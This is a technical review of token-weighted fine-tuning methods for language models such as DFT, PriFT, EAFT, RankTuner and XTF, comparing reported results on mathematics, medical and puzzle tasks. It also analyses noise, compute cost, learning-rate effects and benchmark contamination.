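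DFT made the models worse at the puzzles. String similarity between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and the correct ones fell from 44.9 to 10.2 with DFT and rose to 82.5 with plain fine-tuning. Scoring tokens with a frozen base model would give the same initial loss weights but never raise them, so it would probably do no better here.

To find out which tokens cause the difference in mathematics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on tokens from only part of the probability range, with cut-offs based on the untuned model's probabilities. The least probable tenth of tokens accounted for most of plain fine-tuning's poor performance, and training on only the most probable tenth gave the best results. Wang and colleagues found the reverse in medicine, where training on the less probable half of the tokens worked better than training on the more probable half.

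The untuned model gives a probability above 0.55 to 81% of the training tokens, so it must already predict the most probable tenth almost with certainty, and those tokens can teach it hardly any mathematics. Training on them more likely helps by sharpening the model's distribution. Li and colleagues sampled mathematics answers at a temperature of 1.0, where small probabilities on bad tokens ruin many long solutions. Sharpening removes some of those mistakes without adding knowledge. They tested medicine and the puzzles at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks its top token, so sharpening alone changes nothing. Some of the apparent effect of prior strength may therefore come from how they sampled the answers, but that can't explain the 35-point gap on the puzzles.

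Changing the model's size while keeping the task fixed avoids this problem. On general instructions, the DFT-trained model won 41.0% of length-adjusted comparisons with the plainly trained one at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. But the largest model also used a learning rate fifty times lower than the smallest, and a batch size four times smaller. In mathematics, DFT's advantage grew steadily from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the two largest models again used lower learning rates.

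### Why a confident model suffers more from errors

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the −p objective initially improves the model faster than the plain loss at the strong end, while the plain loss is faster at the weak end. The result covers only the first instant of training, and improvement means a higher chance that a token sampled from the model matches the true token, which may differ from the demonstrated one. At the weak end, the model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. At the strong end, the probabilities of the true and demonstrated tokens must add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, and some of those sums must be below 0.95 to leave room for improvement. The proof also assumes one true token and one demonstrated token per context, and a simplified network in which all logits are equally easy to move.

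To see where the reversal comes from, suppose that in one context the model gives the true token a probability of 0.90 and two wrong tokens 0.05 each. The table shows how the true token's probability changes per unit of step size, depending on what the demonstration contains.

| Demonstrated token | Plain loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| The true token | +0.0135 | +0.0122 |
| A slip | −0.1215 | −0.0061 |

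One slip undoes nine correct demonstrations under the plain loss, but only half of one under DFT. Plain training therefore makes the model worse at this context once slips exceed 10% of the demonstrations, while DFT does so only once they exceed two thirds. DFT is better than plain training once slips exceed about 1.2%.

When every demonstration is correct, the plain loss improves the model faster than DFT, even with a strong prior. In this setting, a strong prior favours DFT only because some demonstrations are wrong, and each wrong one harms a confident model more. When the prior is weak, a wrong demonstration does almost no harm. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, one correct demonstration outweighs about 100,000 wrong ones at the first step, and the model learns from it 100,000 times as fast with the plain loss as with DFT.

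The theorem does not cover a model that is confidently wrong, which is the hardest case for any scorer based on the learner. The theorem's weak model favors no answer, whereas a real model may assign a probability of 0.90 to a misconception and 0.02 to the truth. If the demonstration is correct, the plain loss then raises the true token's probability 50 times as fast as DFT does.

To support the strong-prior assumption, Li and colleagues reported that 73% to 81% of training tokens had an initial probability above 0.55 across the four mathematics models. That share measures how often a model agrees with the data, but the choice of weights matters most where the model and data disagree. Two datasets could have the same mean probability even if the surprising tokens were arithmetic slips in one and steps of an unfamiliar method in the other.

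### The same model on different data

In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the data alone seems to change the result. They trained three models on NuminaMath-CoT and, separately, on the smaller OpenR1 set, with the same learning rate and batch size and one pass over each. The table gives Avg@16 as a percentage.

| Learner | NuminaMath: plain | NuminaMath: DFT | OpenR1: plain | OpenR1: DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
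| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 13.0 | 24.2 | 18.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.7 | 32.9 | 19.7 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.9 | 37.3 | 40.6 | 32.2 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT led by more than 13 points on NuminaMath-CoT and trailed by more than 8 on OpenR1. The two smaller models did better with DFT on both datasets.

Data quality is one possible explanation. The OpenR1 solutions come from a strong reasoning model and have passed a check, so a surprising token in them is more likely to be a useful step than an error. But DFT nearly doubled the accuracy of the smaller models relative to plain training on the same solutions. DFT also beat plain training of the 7B model by 3.5 points on ScaleQuest-Math, which is also clean, in Wang and colleagues' runs.

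A second explanation is that only the larger model could learn DeepSeek-R1's way of reasoning. One pass over OpenR1 takes about 59 updates, compared with 262 for NuminaMath-CoT. A 7B model may learn an unfamiliar style in so few updates, while a 1.5B model may lose some of its existing behavior before it has learned the new style. If so, DFT would help the small model by limiting that loss, but it would slow the larger model's learning.

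One run may also have gone wrong. The 7B model trained with DFT on OpenR1 scored 7 points below the 1.5B model trained the same way, and 5 points below its own result on NuminaMath-CoT. Both gaps are odd, and repeating the run with other random seeds would be the easiest way to check whether the reversal is real. Measuring the probability each untuned model assigns to the OpenR1 solutions would then help distinguish between the first two explanations.

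The medical results show how much the conclusion can depend on how models are trained and tested. Both groups used m23k, ten benchmarks and three of the same learners.

| Learner | Li et al.: plain | Li et al.: DFT | Xie et al.: plain | Xie et al.: DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 38.0 | 36.3 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 37.3 |

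The results for LLaMA-3.2-3B fit the idea that DFT's advantage comes partly from sharpening. Li and colleagues always took the most likely token, and plain training beat DFT by 1.7 points. Xie and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and plain training fell 5 points while DFT stayed level. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B don't fit, because DFT fell 7 points with sampling. For that model, Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and Xie and colleagues used 0.00005, which may have mattered more than the sampling.

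Xie and colleagues suggest that strict imitation may work better on some tasks because the demonstrations match the desired answers more closely. That may be true of LLaMA-3.1-8B in medicine, but their fourth medical learner, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse when it imitated the same demonstrations more strictly. It scored 48.5% before training, 47.4% after DFT and 40.4% after plain training, which is the stricter method.

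### Adding entropy

If a dataset contains both errors and knowledge the model lacks, always trusting or always distrusting the prior will be wrong for some tokens. Several methods therefore use a second signal, most often entropy.

In the invented example below, two models each give the demonstrated token a probability of 0.10. The confident model gives another token 0.88 and a third 0.02. The uncertain model spreads its probability over ten tokens, from 0.15 down to 0.05, and the demonstrated token ranks fifth. The table compares the weights under three rules.

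| Case | Entropy in bits | DFT | EAFT | RankTuner for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Uncertain | 3.26 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

DFT does not distinguish between the two cases. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) weights each token by the entropy over the model's k most likely tokens, divided by the logarithm of k, with k = 20 here. This gives the uncertain case five times the weight of the confident one. Xie and colleagues say EAFT is meant to reduce destructive updates, and a demonstration that contradicts a confident prediction produces a large destructive update.

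RankTuner, Yu and colleagues' method, makes the opposite choice and gives the confident case twice the weight of the uncertain one. It compares the demonstrated token's rank with the expected rank of a token sampled from the model. In the confident case, the token ranks second where the expected rank is 1.14, so the model did worse than its confidence implied. In the uncertain case, the token ranks fifth where the expected rank is 4.67, so the model did about as well as its uncertainty implied.

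In training, the method replaces the two ranks with an approximation based on probability and entropy. It multiplies the loss by

(p × s)^(−K),

where s is a lower bound on the expected rank, worked out from the entropy, and K shrinks as the token's rank or this bound grows. For mathematics, Yu and colleagues multiply the result by p as well, which gives the weights in the table.

The two methods differ because entropy doesn't indicate whether a confident model is right. EAFT protects a correct model from errors in the training data, but it does little to correct a misconception. RankTuner corrects misconceptions faster, but it also reinforces errors in the data. The methods are more similar, at least in principle, when the model is uncertain, since an improbable token may then be just another wording. But EAFT still trains on that token at three quarters of full strength.

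RankTuner also requires the developer to decide beforehand whether to trust the model's prior on the subject, because entropy doesn't indicate this. With the extra factor of p, a token's weight rises with its probability. Yu and colleagues leave that factor out for general fine-tuning, so the weight falls as the probability rises.

They compared the methods after training on 10,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples. The table gives averages over the five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

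| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B Avg@16 | Pass@16 | Qwen3-8B Avg@16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15.1 | 57.3 | 33.1 | 57.7 |
| Plain | 23.4 | 57.2 | 25.1 | 56.0 |
| EAFT | 24.0 | 55.7 | 26.2 | 59.9 |
| DFT | 34.6 | 53.8 | 38.6 | 56.7 |
| TALR | 37.5 | 59.9 | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| RankTuner | 37.3 | 63.3 | 40.7 | 66.3 |

EAFT's mean accuracy was about a point above plain fine-tuning's, so in mathematics entropy wasn't a substitute for discounting improbable tokens. RankTuner adds entropy to DFT's factor of p, which raised mean accuracy by 2 to 3 points and coverage by more than 9. This suggests that DFT loses coverage partly because it treats confident and uncertain positions alike. An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B supports this explanation. When Yu and colleagues removed the entropy term, accuracy on AIME24 fell at every number of attempts, though AIME24 has only 30 problems.

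The ranking changed on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, where the mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.5% with DFT, 42.3% with plain fine-tuning, 48.6% with EAFT and 53.6% with RankTuner. Compared with plain fine-tuning, DFT had made the model much better at mathematics but much worse at answering science questions.

All of these entropies come from the current policy, but any model could supply them. The choice of model seems to matter less for EAFT than for DFT. DFT gives a token more weight as the learner grows more confident in it, while EAFT gives a position less weight as the learner grows more confident there, so EAFT's scores don't reinforce themselves in the same way. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that freezing EAFT's scores improved its coverage by less than a point.

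### Testing for novelty and relevance

*Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents XTF, a method that scores each response token with the base model before training. XTF uses three separate tests instead of one combined score and masks any token that fails at least one of them.

The first test is reasoning importance, which XTF measures by the base model's attention to the token. The second is knowledge novelty, which XTF treats as absent if the base model already gives the token a probability above 0.95. The third is task relevance. XTF compares the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with an average embedding for the subject, and masks a group of tokens whose embeddings are far from that average.

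The main tests covered seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, some of them trained with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Across ten combinations of model and training method, mean accuracy on GSM8K was 37.1% with plain fine-tuning, 40.5% with Rho-1's token selection, 41.0% with Token Cleaning and 45.7% with XTF. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the means were 30.4%, 33.5%, 33.7% and 37.1%, in the same order. Before training, the 14B DeepSeek model scored lower on GSM8K than the 7B one, so the absolute scores may partly reflect whether a model finishes its answer in the expected form.

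In an ablation with three models on both tasks, mean accuracy was 30.7% without any filter, 32.0% with the importance test alone, 33.3% with relevance alone, 34.5% with novelty alone and 40.1% with all three. Novelty was the most useful single test, which is surprising because a token with a probability above 0.95 produces a gradient of less than 0.05 on its own logit. Removing such tokens should change little, unless their large number makes up for their small gradients.

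This result also conflicts with the mathematics experiment in which Li and colleagues got their best result by training on only the most probable tenth of tokens, nearly all of which XTF would mask. The two experiments used different data and models. XTF's mathematics ablation used GSM8K and included LLaMA and Mistral models that scored under 10% before training, whereas Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had a strong mathematical prior. A model whose main problem is that it too often samples unlikely tokens may benefit from training on what it already knows, while one that can't yet do the task may do better to concentrate on what is new to it.

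None of the three tests checks whether a token is correct. In the solution about the two Mondays, the wrong "3" would pass the novelty test if the base model gave it a low probability. It would probably pass the importance test too, because it is a number in a mathematics problem and the next step depends on it. The relevance test can't detect the error because XTF computes token embeddings without context, so every "3" in the dataset gets the same relevance score whether it is right or wrong.

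### Giving surprising tokens more weight

PriFT and XTF's novelty test both use a frozen base model to measure how surprising a token is. PriFT treats high surprise as a reason to doubt the token, while the novelty test, like *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treats it as a sign that the model can learn something from the token.

In the earlier two-token example, 70% of the demonstrations use A, but the base model gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.8. Weighting by these probabilities, as PriFT does, cuts the learner's use of A to 23%. Weighting by one minus the probability instead raises it to 91%, which helps if A is correct but does harm if A is a common mistake.

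In mathematics, emphasising surprising tokens has worked badly. Yu and colleagues tested OverTone, which they describe as overemphasising tokens that the model currently gets wrong. It averaged 21.9% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 16.6% on Qwen3-8B. Both scores were below plain fine-tuning, and the second was half the accuracy of the untuned Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute this to noisy supervision, which they say does more harm when the model has a strong prior. OverTone also changes the rule in other ways, so the result is only indirect evidence about weights computed with a frozen base model.

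Surprise under the base is a better test of whether a token is new than of whether it is right, so we need a second model to assess correctness. For example, we could weight each token by one minus the base's probability, multiplied by a teacher's probability. In the running example, where the learner starts from the base, the missing knowledge would get a weight of 0.83, the closing bracket 0.02 and the slip 0.001, so the bracket would no longer outweigh the missing knowledge as it does with teacher weighting alone. This weighting still depends on the teacher being right, and the new fact would keep its high weight even after the learner had mastered it, because the base's probability stays fixed.

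### When a weight of zero is too much

Non-negative weights limit what even a perfect error detector can achieve, because giving an error zero weight doesn't reduce the learner's existing tendency to make it. Correct demonstrations in the same context would reduce that tendency, but in a long solution the exact context may never occur again. Later steps that follow from the error also keep their own weight, so they still train the learner to continue as if the error were correct.

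A negative weight would push the token's probability down, but it would keep pushing after the token had almost disappeared. With a weight of −1 on the ordinary loss, the push on the token's logit has size 1 − p, which grows from 0.6 at p = 0.4 to 0.999 at p = 0.001. A frozen weight wouldn't counter this growth, but multiplying by the current policy's probability, as DFT does, would reduce the push to 0.001 at p = 0.001.

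Lowering the slip's probability also doesn't ensure that the correct token gains it. The update that lowers the slip's logit raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose the learner gives the slip 0.40, another wrong token 0.50 and the correct token 0.10. The update then raises the other wrong token's logit five times as much as the correct one's, so most of the slip's lost probability goes to another error. Only a source of alternatives, such as the teacher in Target-SFT, can direct the probability to the correct token.

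Negative weights also do more harm than zero weights when the scorer mistakes missing knowledge for an error. A zero weight means the learner isn't trained on the fact, while a negative weight trains it to make the fact's tokens less likely. A developer would therefore need a more reliable scorer to use negative weights than to use zero weights.

### Planting known errors

Natural datasets don't label their errors, so experimenters have to plant some to see how a method treats them. Li and colleagues did this with OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on about 5,000 questions, once with the original answers and once with some of them changed, and tested the models on 500 other questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

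| Learner | Untuned | Clean: plain | Clean: DFT | Noisy: plain | Noisy: DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.2 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |

With clean answers, plain fine-tuning beat DFT by 1.6 and 4.8 points, which agrees with the calculation that a strong prior alone doesn't favour DFT. When the data included wrong answers, DFT lost less than 2 points, while plain fine-tuning fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

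The size of that fall is hard to explain. Li and colleagues describe the noise as small, but if they had changed 10% of the answers at random, the correct answer would still have been by far the most common label for each kind of question. A model trained with an unweighted loss that reproduced those frequencies would be right about 90% of the time. A fall to the level of guessing suggests that the noise was heavier or more systematic, or that training became unstable.

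They also class the clean version of this task as model-weak and the noisy version as model-strong, although both versions use the same models and questions, and untuned accuracy is above 80% in both. So the labels depend more on the quality of the data than on the strength of the prior. A developer who judged the task by the model's prior alone would have chosen DFT for both versions and done worse on the clean one.

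The experiment changes the loss but not the scoring model, so it can't show whether a frozen base model or a teacher would resist the errors better than the current policy. Yu and colleagues' noise-insertion test doesn't settle this either. It measures how highly three indicators rank the planted noise, and all three are based on the learner's own predictions.

A direct comparison would plant slips and new facts in the same dataset, choosing both so that the untuned learner gives them about the same low probability. Training with each scoring model under the same weighting rule would then show how many slips and how many facts the learner picks up. The new facts would have to be true ones that the teacher knows and the learner doesn't, because a teacher can't recognise an invented fact any better than the learner can. The number of repetitions would also matter, because scoring with the current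 policy gives a repeated token more weight as it becomes familiar, whether it is a slip or a fact.

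## Cost, access and fair comparison

The choice of scoring model affects how much compute training takes as well as what the learner learns. In each training step, the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. If one forward pass over the training set takes F units of compute, training for E epochs (passes over the data) takes about 3EF. DFT adds nothing to this because it reuses the learner's own probabilities.

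According to Wang and colleagues, scoring with a frozen base model takes one extra forward pass over the training data, however long training lasts. If training on each example takes three times the compute of a forward pass, the overhead is 1/(3E) of the training compute, where E is the number of epochs. If compute is proportional to parameter count, a forward pass through a 7B teacher takes 4.7 times as much compute as one through a 1.5B learner. A scorer that changes during training, such as a moving average of the learner, needs a new pass every epoch, so its relative overhead doesn't shrink as training gets longer.

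| Scoring model | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Frozen base | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| Moving average of the learner | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 7B teacher for a 1.5B learner | 156% | 78% | 52% |

Excess loss can also take a lot of compute. If the reference is as large as the learner and trains for one epoch on a fifth as much data, training it takes 0.6F and scoring the data with two fixed models takes 2F. Together, these add 87% to the compute for one epoch of training the learner. Methods that drop tokens save little compute, because the learner still has to process the dropped tokens as context.

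Reusing fixed scores across training runs lowers their overhead. If a developer trains five versions of a learner for one epoch each, perhaps to compare learning rates, all five can use the same scores. The overhead then falls to 7% when the frozen base does the scoring and to 31% when the 7B teacher does.

Accuracy tables usually don't account for differences in computation. Wang and colleagues trained every method on the same 100,000 mathematics examples for one epoch, so PriFT used about a third more computation than DFT. With the same amount of computation, DFT could have trained on about 133,000 examples. The extra examples seem unlikely to close a gap of nearly 15 points in Pass@16, but they could reverse a half-point difference in mean accuracy.

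### Storing one number or many

The weighted loss uses only one number from the scoring model at each position, so a developer can compute the weights in advance, save them and unload the scoring model. PriFT therefore needs no extra GPU memory during training. By contrast, a method that matches the scoring model's whole distribution needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

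A dataset of 100,000 responses with 400 tokens each contains 40 million tokens. At two bytes per number, storing one weight per token takes 80 megabytes, while storing full distributions over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take 12 terabytes.

Xie and colleagues avoided most of this by saving only the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, which would take about 15 gigabytes in the example. This truncation may affect what the learner learns. If all other tokens are assigned zero probability, Target-SFT's blend excludes them too, because it multiplies the two models' probabilities. Training then lowers the probabilities the learner gives to its many unlikely tokens, which could raise accuracy at a sampling temperature of 1.0 whether or not the teacher's preferences are good. The distillation baseline used the same saved data, so the truncation can't explain Target-SFT's lead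 over distillation, but it might explain part of its lead over DFT.

### Scorers that split text differently

Token weights work most simply when the scorer and the learner use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The current policy always shares the learner's tokeniser, and so does the frozen base unless a developer adds new tokens to the vocabulary before fine-tuning, such as a marker for the start of a reasoning section. The base was not trained on those tokens, so PriFT-prob would give them near-zero weights throughout training. It would make sense to set those weights to 1 by hand.

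A teacher from another model family may split the same text into different tokens. One tokeniser might split "250" into three digits, for example, while another keeps it whole. Xie and colleagues' teachers and Wang and colleagues' borrowed scorers came from the learner's own family, so their results don't show how much a tokeniser mismatch matters.

One solution is to score longer spans, between points where both tokenisers have a boundary. The log-probabilities of the tokens in a span add up to the log-probability of the whole span, so excess loss works fairly well on spans, but weights based on token probabilities lose detail. Suppose the teacher gives the three pieces of a drug's name probabilities of 0.02, 0.99 and 0.99, but the developer knows only their product. Splitting that product evenly gives each piece a weight of 0.27, which is far too high for the first piece and far too low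 for the other two. Matching whole distributions is even harder, because many tokens in one vocabulary have no counterpart in the other.

### Teachers behind commercial interfaces

A developer using a closed model has access only to what the provider's interface returns. Teacher weighting needs the probability of each token in text the developer supplies, but these interfaces are designed mainly to generate new text.

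OpenAI's *Create completion* reference describes one option that repeats the prompt in the output and another that returns log-probabilities for up to five of the most likely output tokens. It names only three models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three, and OpenAI has since removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns, so they are probably no longer available. OpenAI says the completions endpoint received its final update in July 2023. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and lists the responses and chat endpoints for that model instead. A current commercial model therefore may not be able to score demonstrations.

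If an interface returns probabilities only for the next token it generates but accepts an unfinished reply, a developer can still score a demonstration by submitting it repeatedly, one token longer each time. For a 100-token prompt and a 500-token response, this takes 500 requests and about 175,000 input tokens, or 290 times as many tokens as a single pass.

If the interface lists only the five most likely tokens, the probability of a demonstrated token outside the list is unknown, though it can't exceed one sixth. Treating it as zero does little harm to teacher weighting, which would give most such tokens a small weight anyway. But excess loss can't be used for these tokens, because the score depends on whether the probability is 0.05 or 0.001.

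A closed model can still write demonstrations or judge tokens in its text output, as Gemini-3-Pro did when it labelled tokens for ProFit. A teacher with downloadable weights is the safer choice for scoring token surprise, because no provider can withdraw it halfway through a project.

### Weights and the learning rate

Token weights change the average size of the loss, which can act like a change in the learning rate. If one method's weights average 0.8 and another's average 0.3, a difference in accuracy may partly reflect how far each update moved the learner. AdamW compensates for most of a constant difference in scale, but less well for one that changes during training, such as the rise in DFT's average weight as the learner becomes more confident.

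Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating their Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs with weights rescaled to average 1, either across each batch or within each response. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Method | Avg@16: original | Per batch | Per response | Pass@16: original | Per batch | Per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 56.5 |
| IDFT | 35.5 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 52.5 |
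| TALR | 36.7 | 37.2 | 35.6 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| ASFT | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.7 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Both PriFT versions stayed ahead after rescaling, so the scale of the weights doesn't explain their advantage, though it does affect its size. PriFT-prob's lead over DFT in Pass@16 was 14.8 points with the original weights, 10.4 with rescaling per batch and 13.7 with rescaling per response. Its lead in mean accuracy ranged from 2.3 to 3.8 points. The order of the other methods was less stable. For example, IDFT had the lowest mean accuracy with the original weights but the highest of the four non-PriFT methods with rescaling per batch.

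Rescaling weights within each response also changes the weighting rule, because an unfamiliar solution then counts as much per token as a familiar one. With raw probabilities as weights, a response whose token probabilities average 0.9 counts 1.8 times as much per token as one whose token probabilities average 0.5.

None of these reruns tunes the learning rate separately for each method. Wang and colleagues used 0.00005 for all their mathematics runs, which may suit some methods better than others. In the Galician experiment, lowering the learning rate let unweighted fine-tuning match TALR, so an untuned baseline can make a weighting method look better than it is.

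### Random variation and small benchmarks

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, because the data order and the sampled answers vary. Wang and colleagues ran each method three times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got these means and standard deviations.

| Method | Avg@16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 23.3 ± 0.4 | 55.3 ± 0.9 |
| DFT | 36.3 ± 0.4 | 55.0 ± 1.1 |
| TALR | 36.6 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.7 |
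| ASFT | 36.0 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 1.2 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 68.5 ± 1.0 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.8 ± 0.8 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |

DFT and PriFT-prob differ by far more than this variation on both measures. The two PriFT versions don't, and neither do DFT, TALR and ASFT in mean accuracy. As a rough guide, with a standard deviation of 0.4, two single runs of equally good methods can easily differ by a point in Avg@16. In Pass@16 they can differ by almost three points. Many published leads are smaller than that and come from one run per method.

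Repeated runs don't show how much a result depends on which problems are in the test. In the main Qwen2.5-Math-7B comparison, the number of problems solved at least once was higher for PriFT-prob than for DFT by nine on AIME24 and seven on AMC23. Those two benchmarks have only 70 problems in total, but the 16 extra solved problems account for 9.5 points of PriFT-prob's 14.8-point lead in average score. The lead would be 9.4 points if the average weighted every problem equally instead of every benchmark. That is still a large lead, and PriFT-prob was ahead on all five benchmarks.

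### Rankings that depend on the measure

Mean accuracy and Pass@16 can rank the same methods differently. In that comparison, EAFT had the lowest mean accuracy of the six fine-tuning methods other than PriFT, but the third-highest Pass@16. DFT had the lowest Pass@16 of the six, although its mean accuracy was 12 points higher than that of unweighted fine-tuning.

Mean accuracy is the better measure if users will see a single answer, but pass@16 is better if a checker can pick out a correct answer from many or if reinforcement learning will follow. Pass@16 is useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

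### Benchmarks the base may have seen

Much of the evidence for trusting the learner's prior comes from testing Qwen models on public mathematics benchmarks, whose problems the models may have seen during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they completed the rest word for word. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and LLaMA-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Given only this part of each problem, Qwen also answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for LLaMA. Neither model completed any problem exactly on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5.

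The next table sets Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rates beside Wang and colleagues' results for the same model on four of their benchmarks. (The AMC figures come from different sets, with 83 problems in the completion test and 40 in the accuracy test.)

| Benchmark | Completed exactly | DFT Avg@16 | PriFT-prob Avg@16 | DFT Pass@16 | PriFT-prob Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 91.8 |
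| AMC | 42.2 | 40.9 | 49.8 | 72.5 | 90.0 |
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 27.6 | 26.4 | 42.6 | 52.2 |

PriFT-prob had higher mean accuracy than DFT on the three benchmarks that Qwen could partly recite, but lower on the one it couldn't. We would expect this if the frozen base helps by preserving memorised answers, but the pattern doesn't hold across models. Among the six models with separate results for each benchmark, DFT had the higher mean accuracy on four for Minerva Math and four for MATH-500.

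The coverage advantage is harder to attribute to exposure, because PriFT-prob had a higher Pass@16 than DFT on Minerva Math for all six models, by an average of 6.9 points. Exposure also doesn't explain why DFT beats unweighted fine-tuning, since DFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mean accuracy on Minerva Math from 17.3% to 27.6%. Wang and colleagues' medical tests also reduce the risk of contamination somewhat, because they used LLaMA-2-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had chosen to limit possible contamination.

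A training signal can look informative when it isn't if the model has already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from random rewards. However, long arithmetic differs enough from competition mathematics that other explanations remain possible.

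They also found that the official chat template lowers the untuned Qwen models' accuracy on MATH-500, so some of the apparent gain from training comes from the models adapting to the template. Wang and colleagues tested their models with the default chat template, so their scores for the untuned models may be too low. This weakens the evidence that PriFT expands coverage beyond the base model's, but it has less effect on comparisons between fine-tuned models.

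A developer could run a similar control for token weights by shuffling each response's weights among its tokens. This keeps the weights' average and spread but breaks the link between each weight and the token it was computed for. If a Qwen model improved nearly as much with shuffled weights, the scoring model's token scores couldn't be the main reason for the gain.
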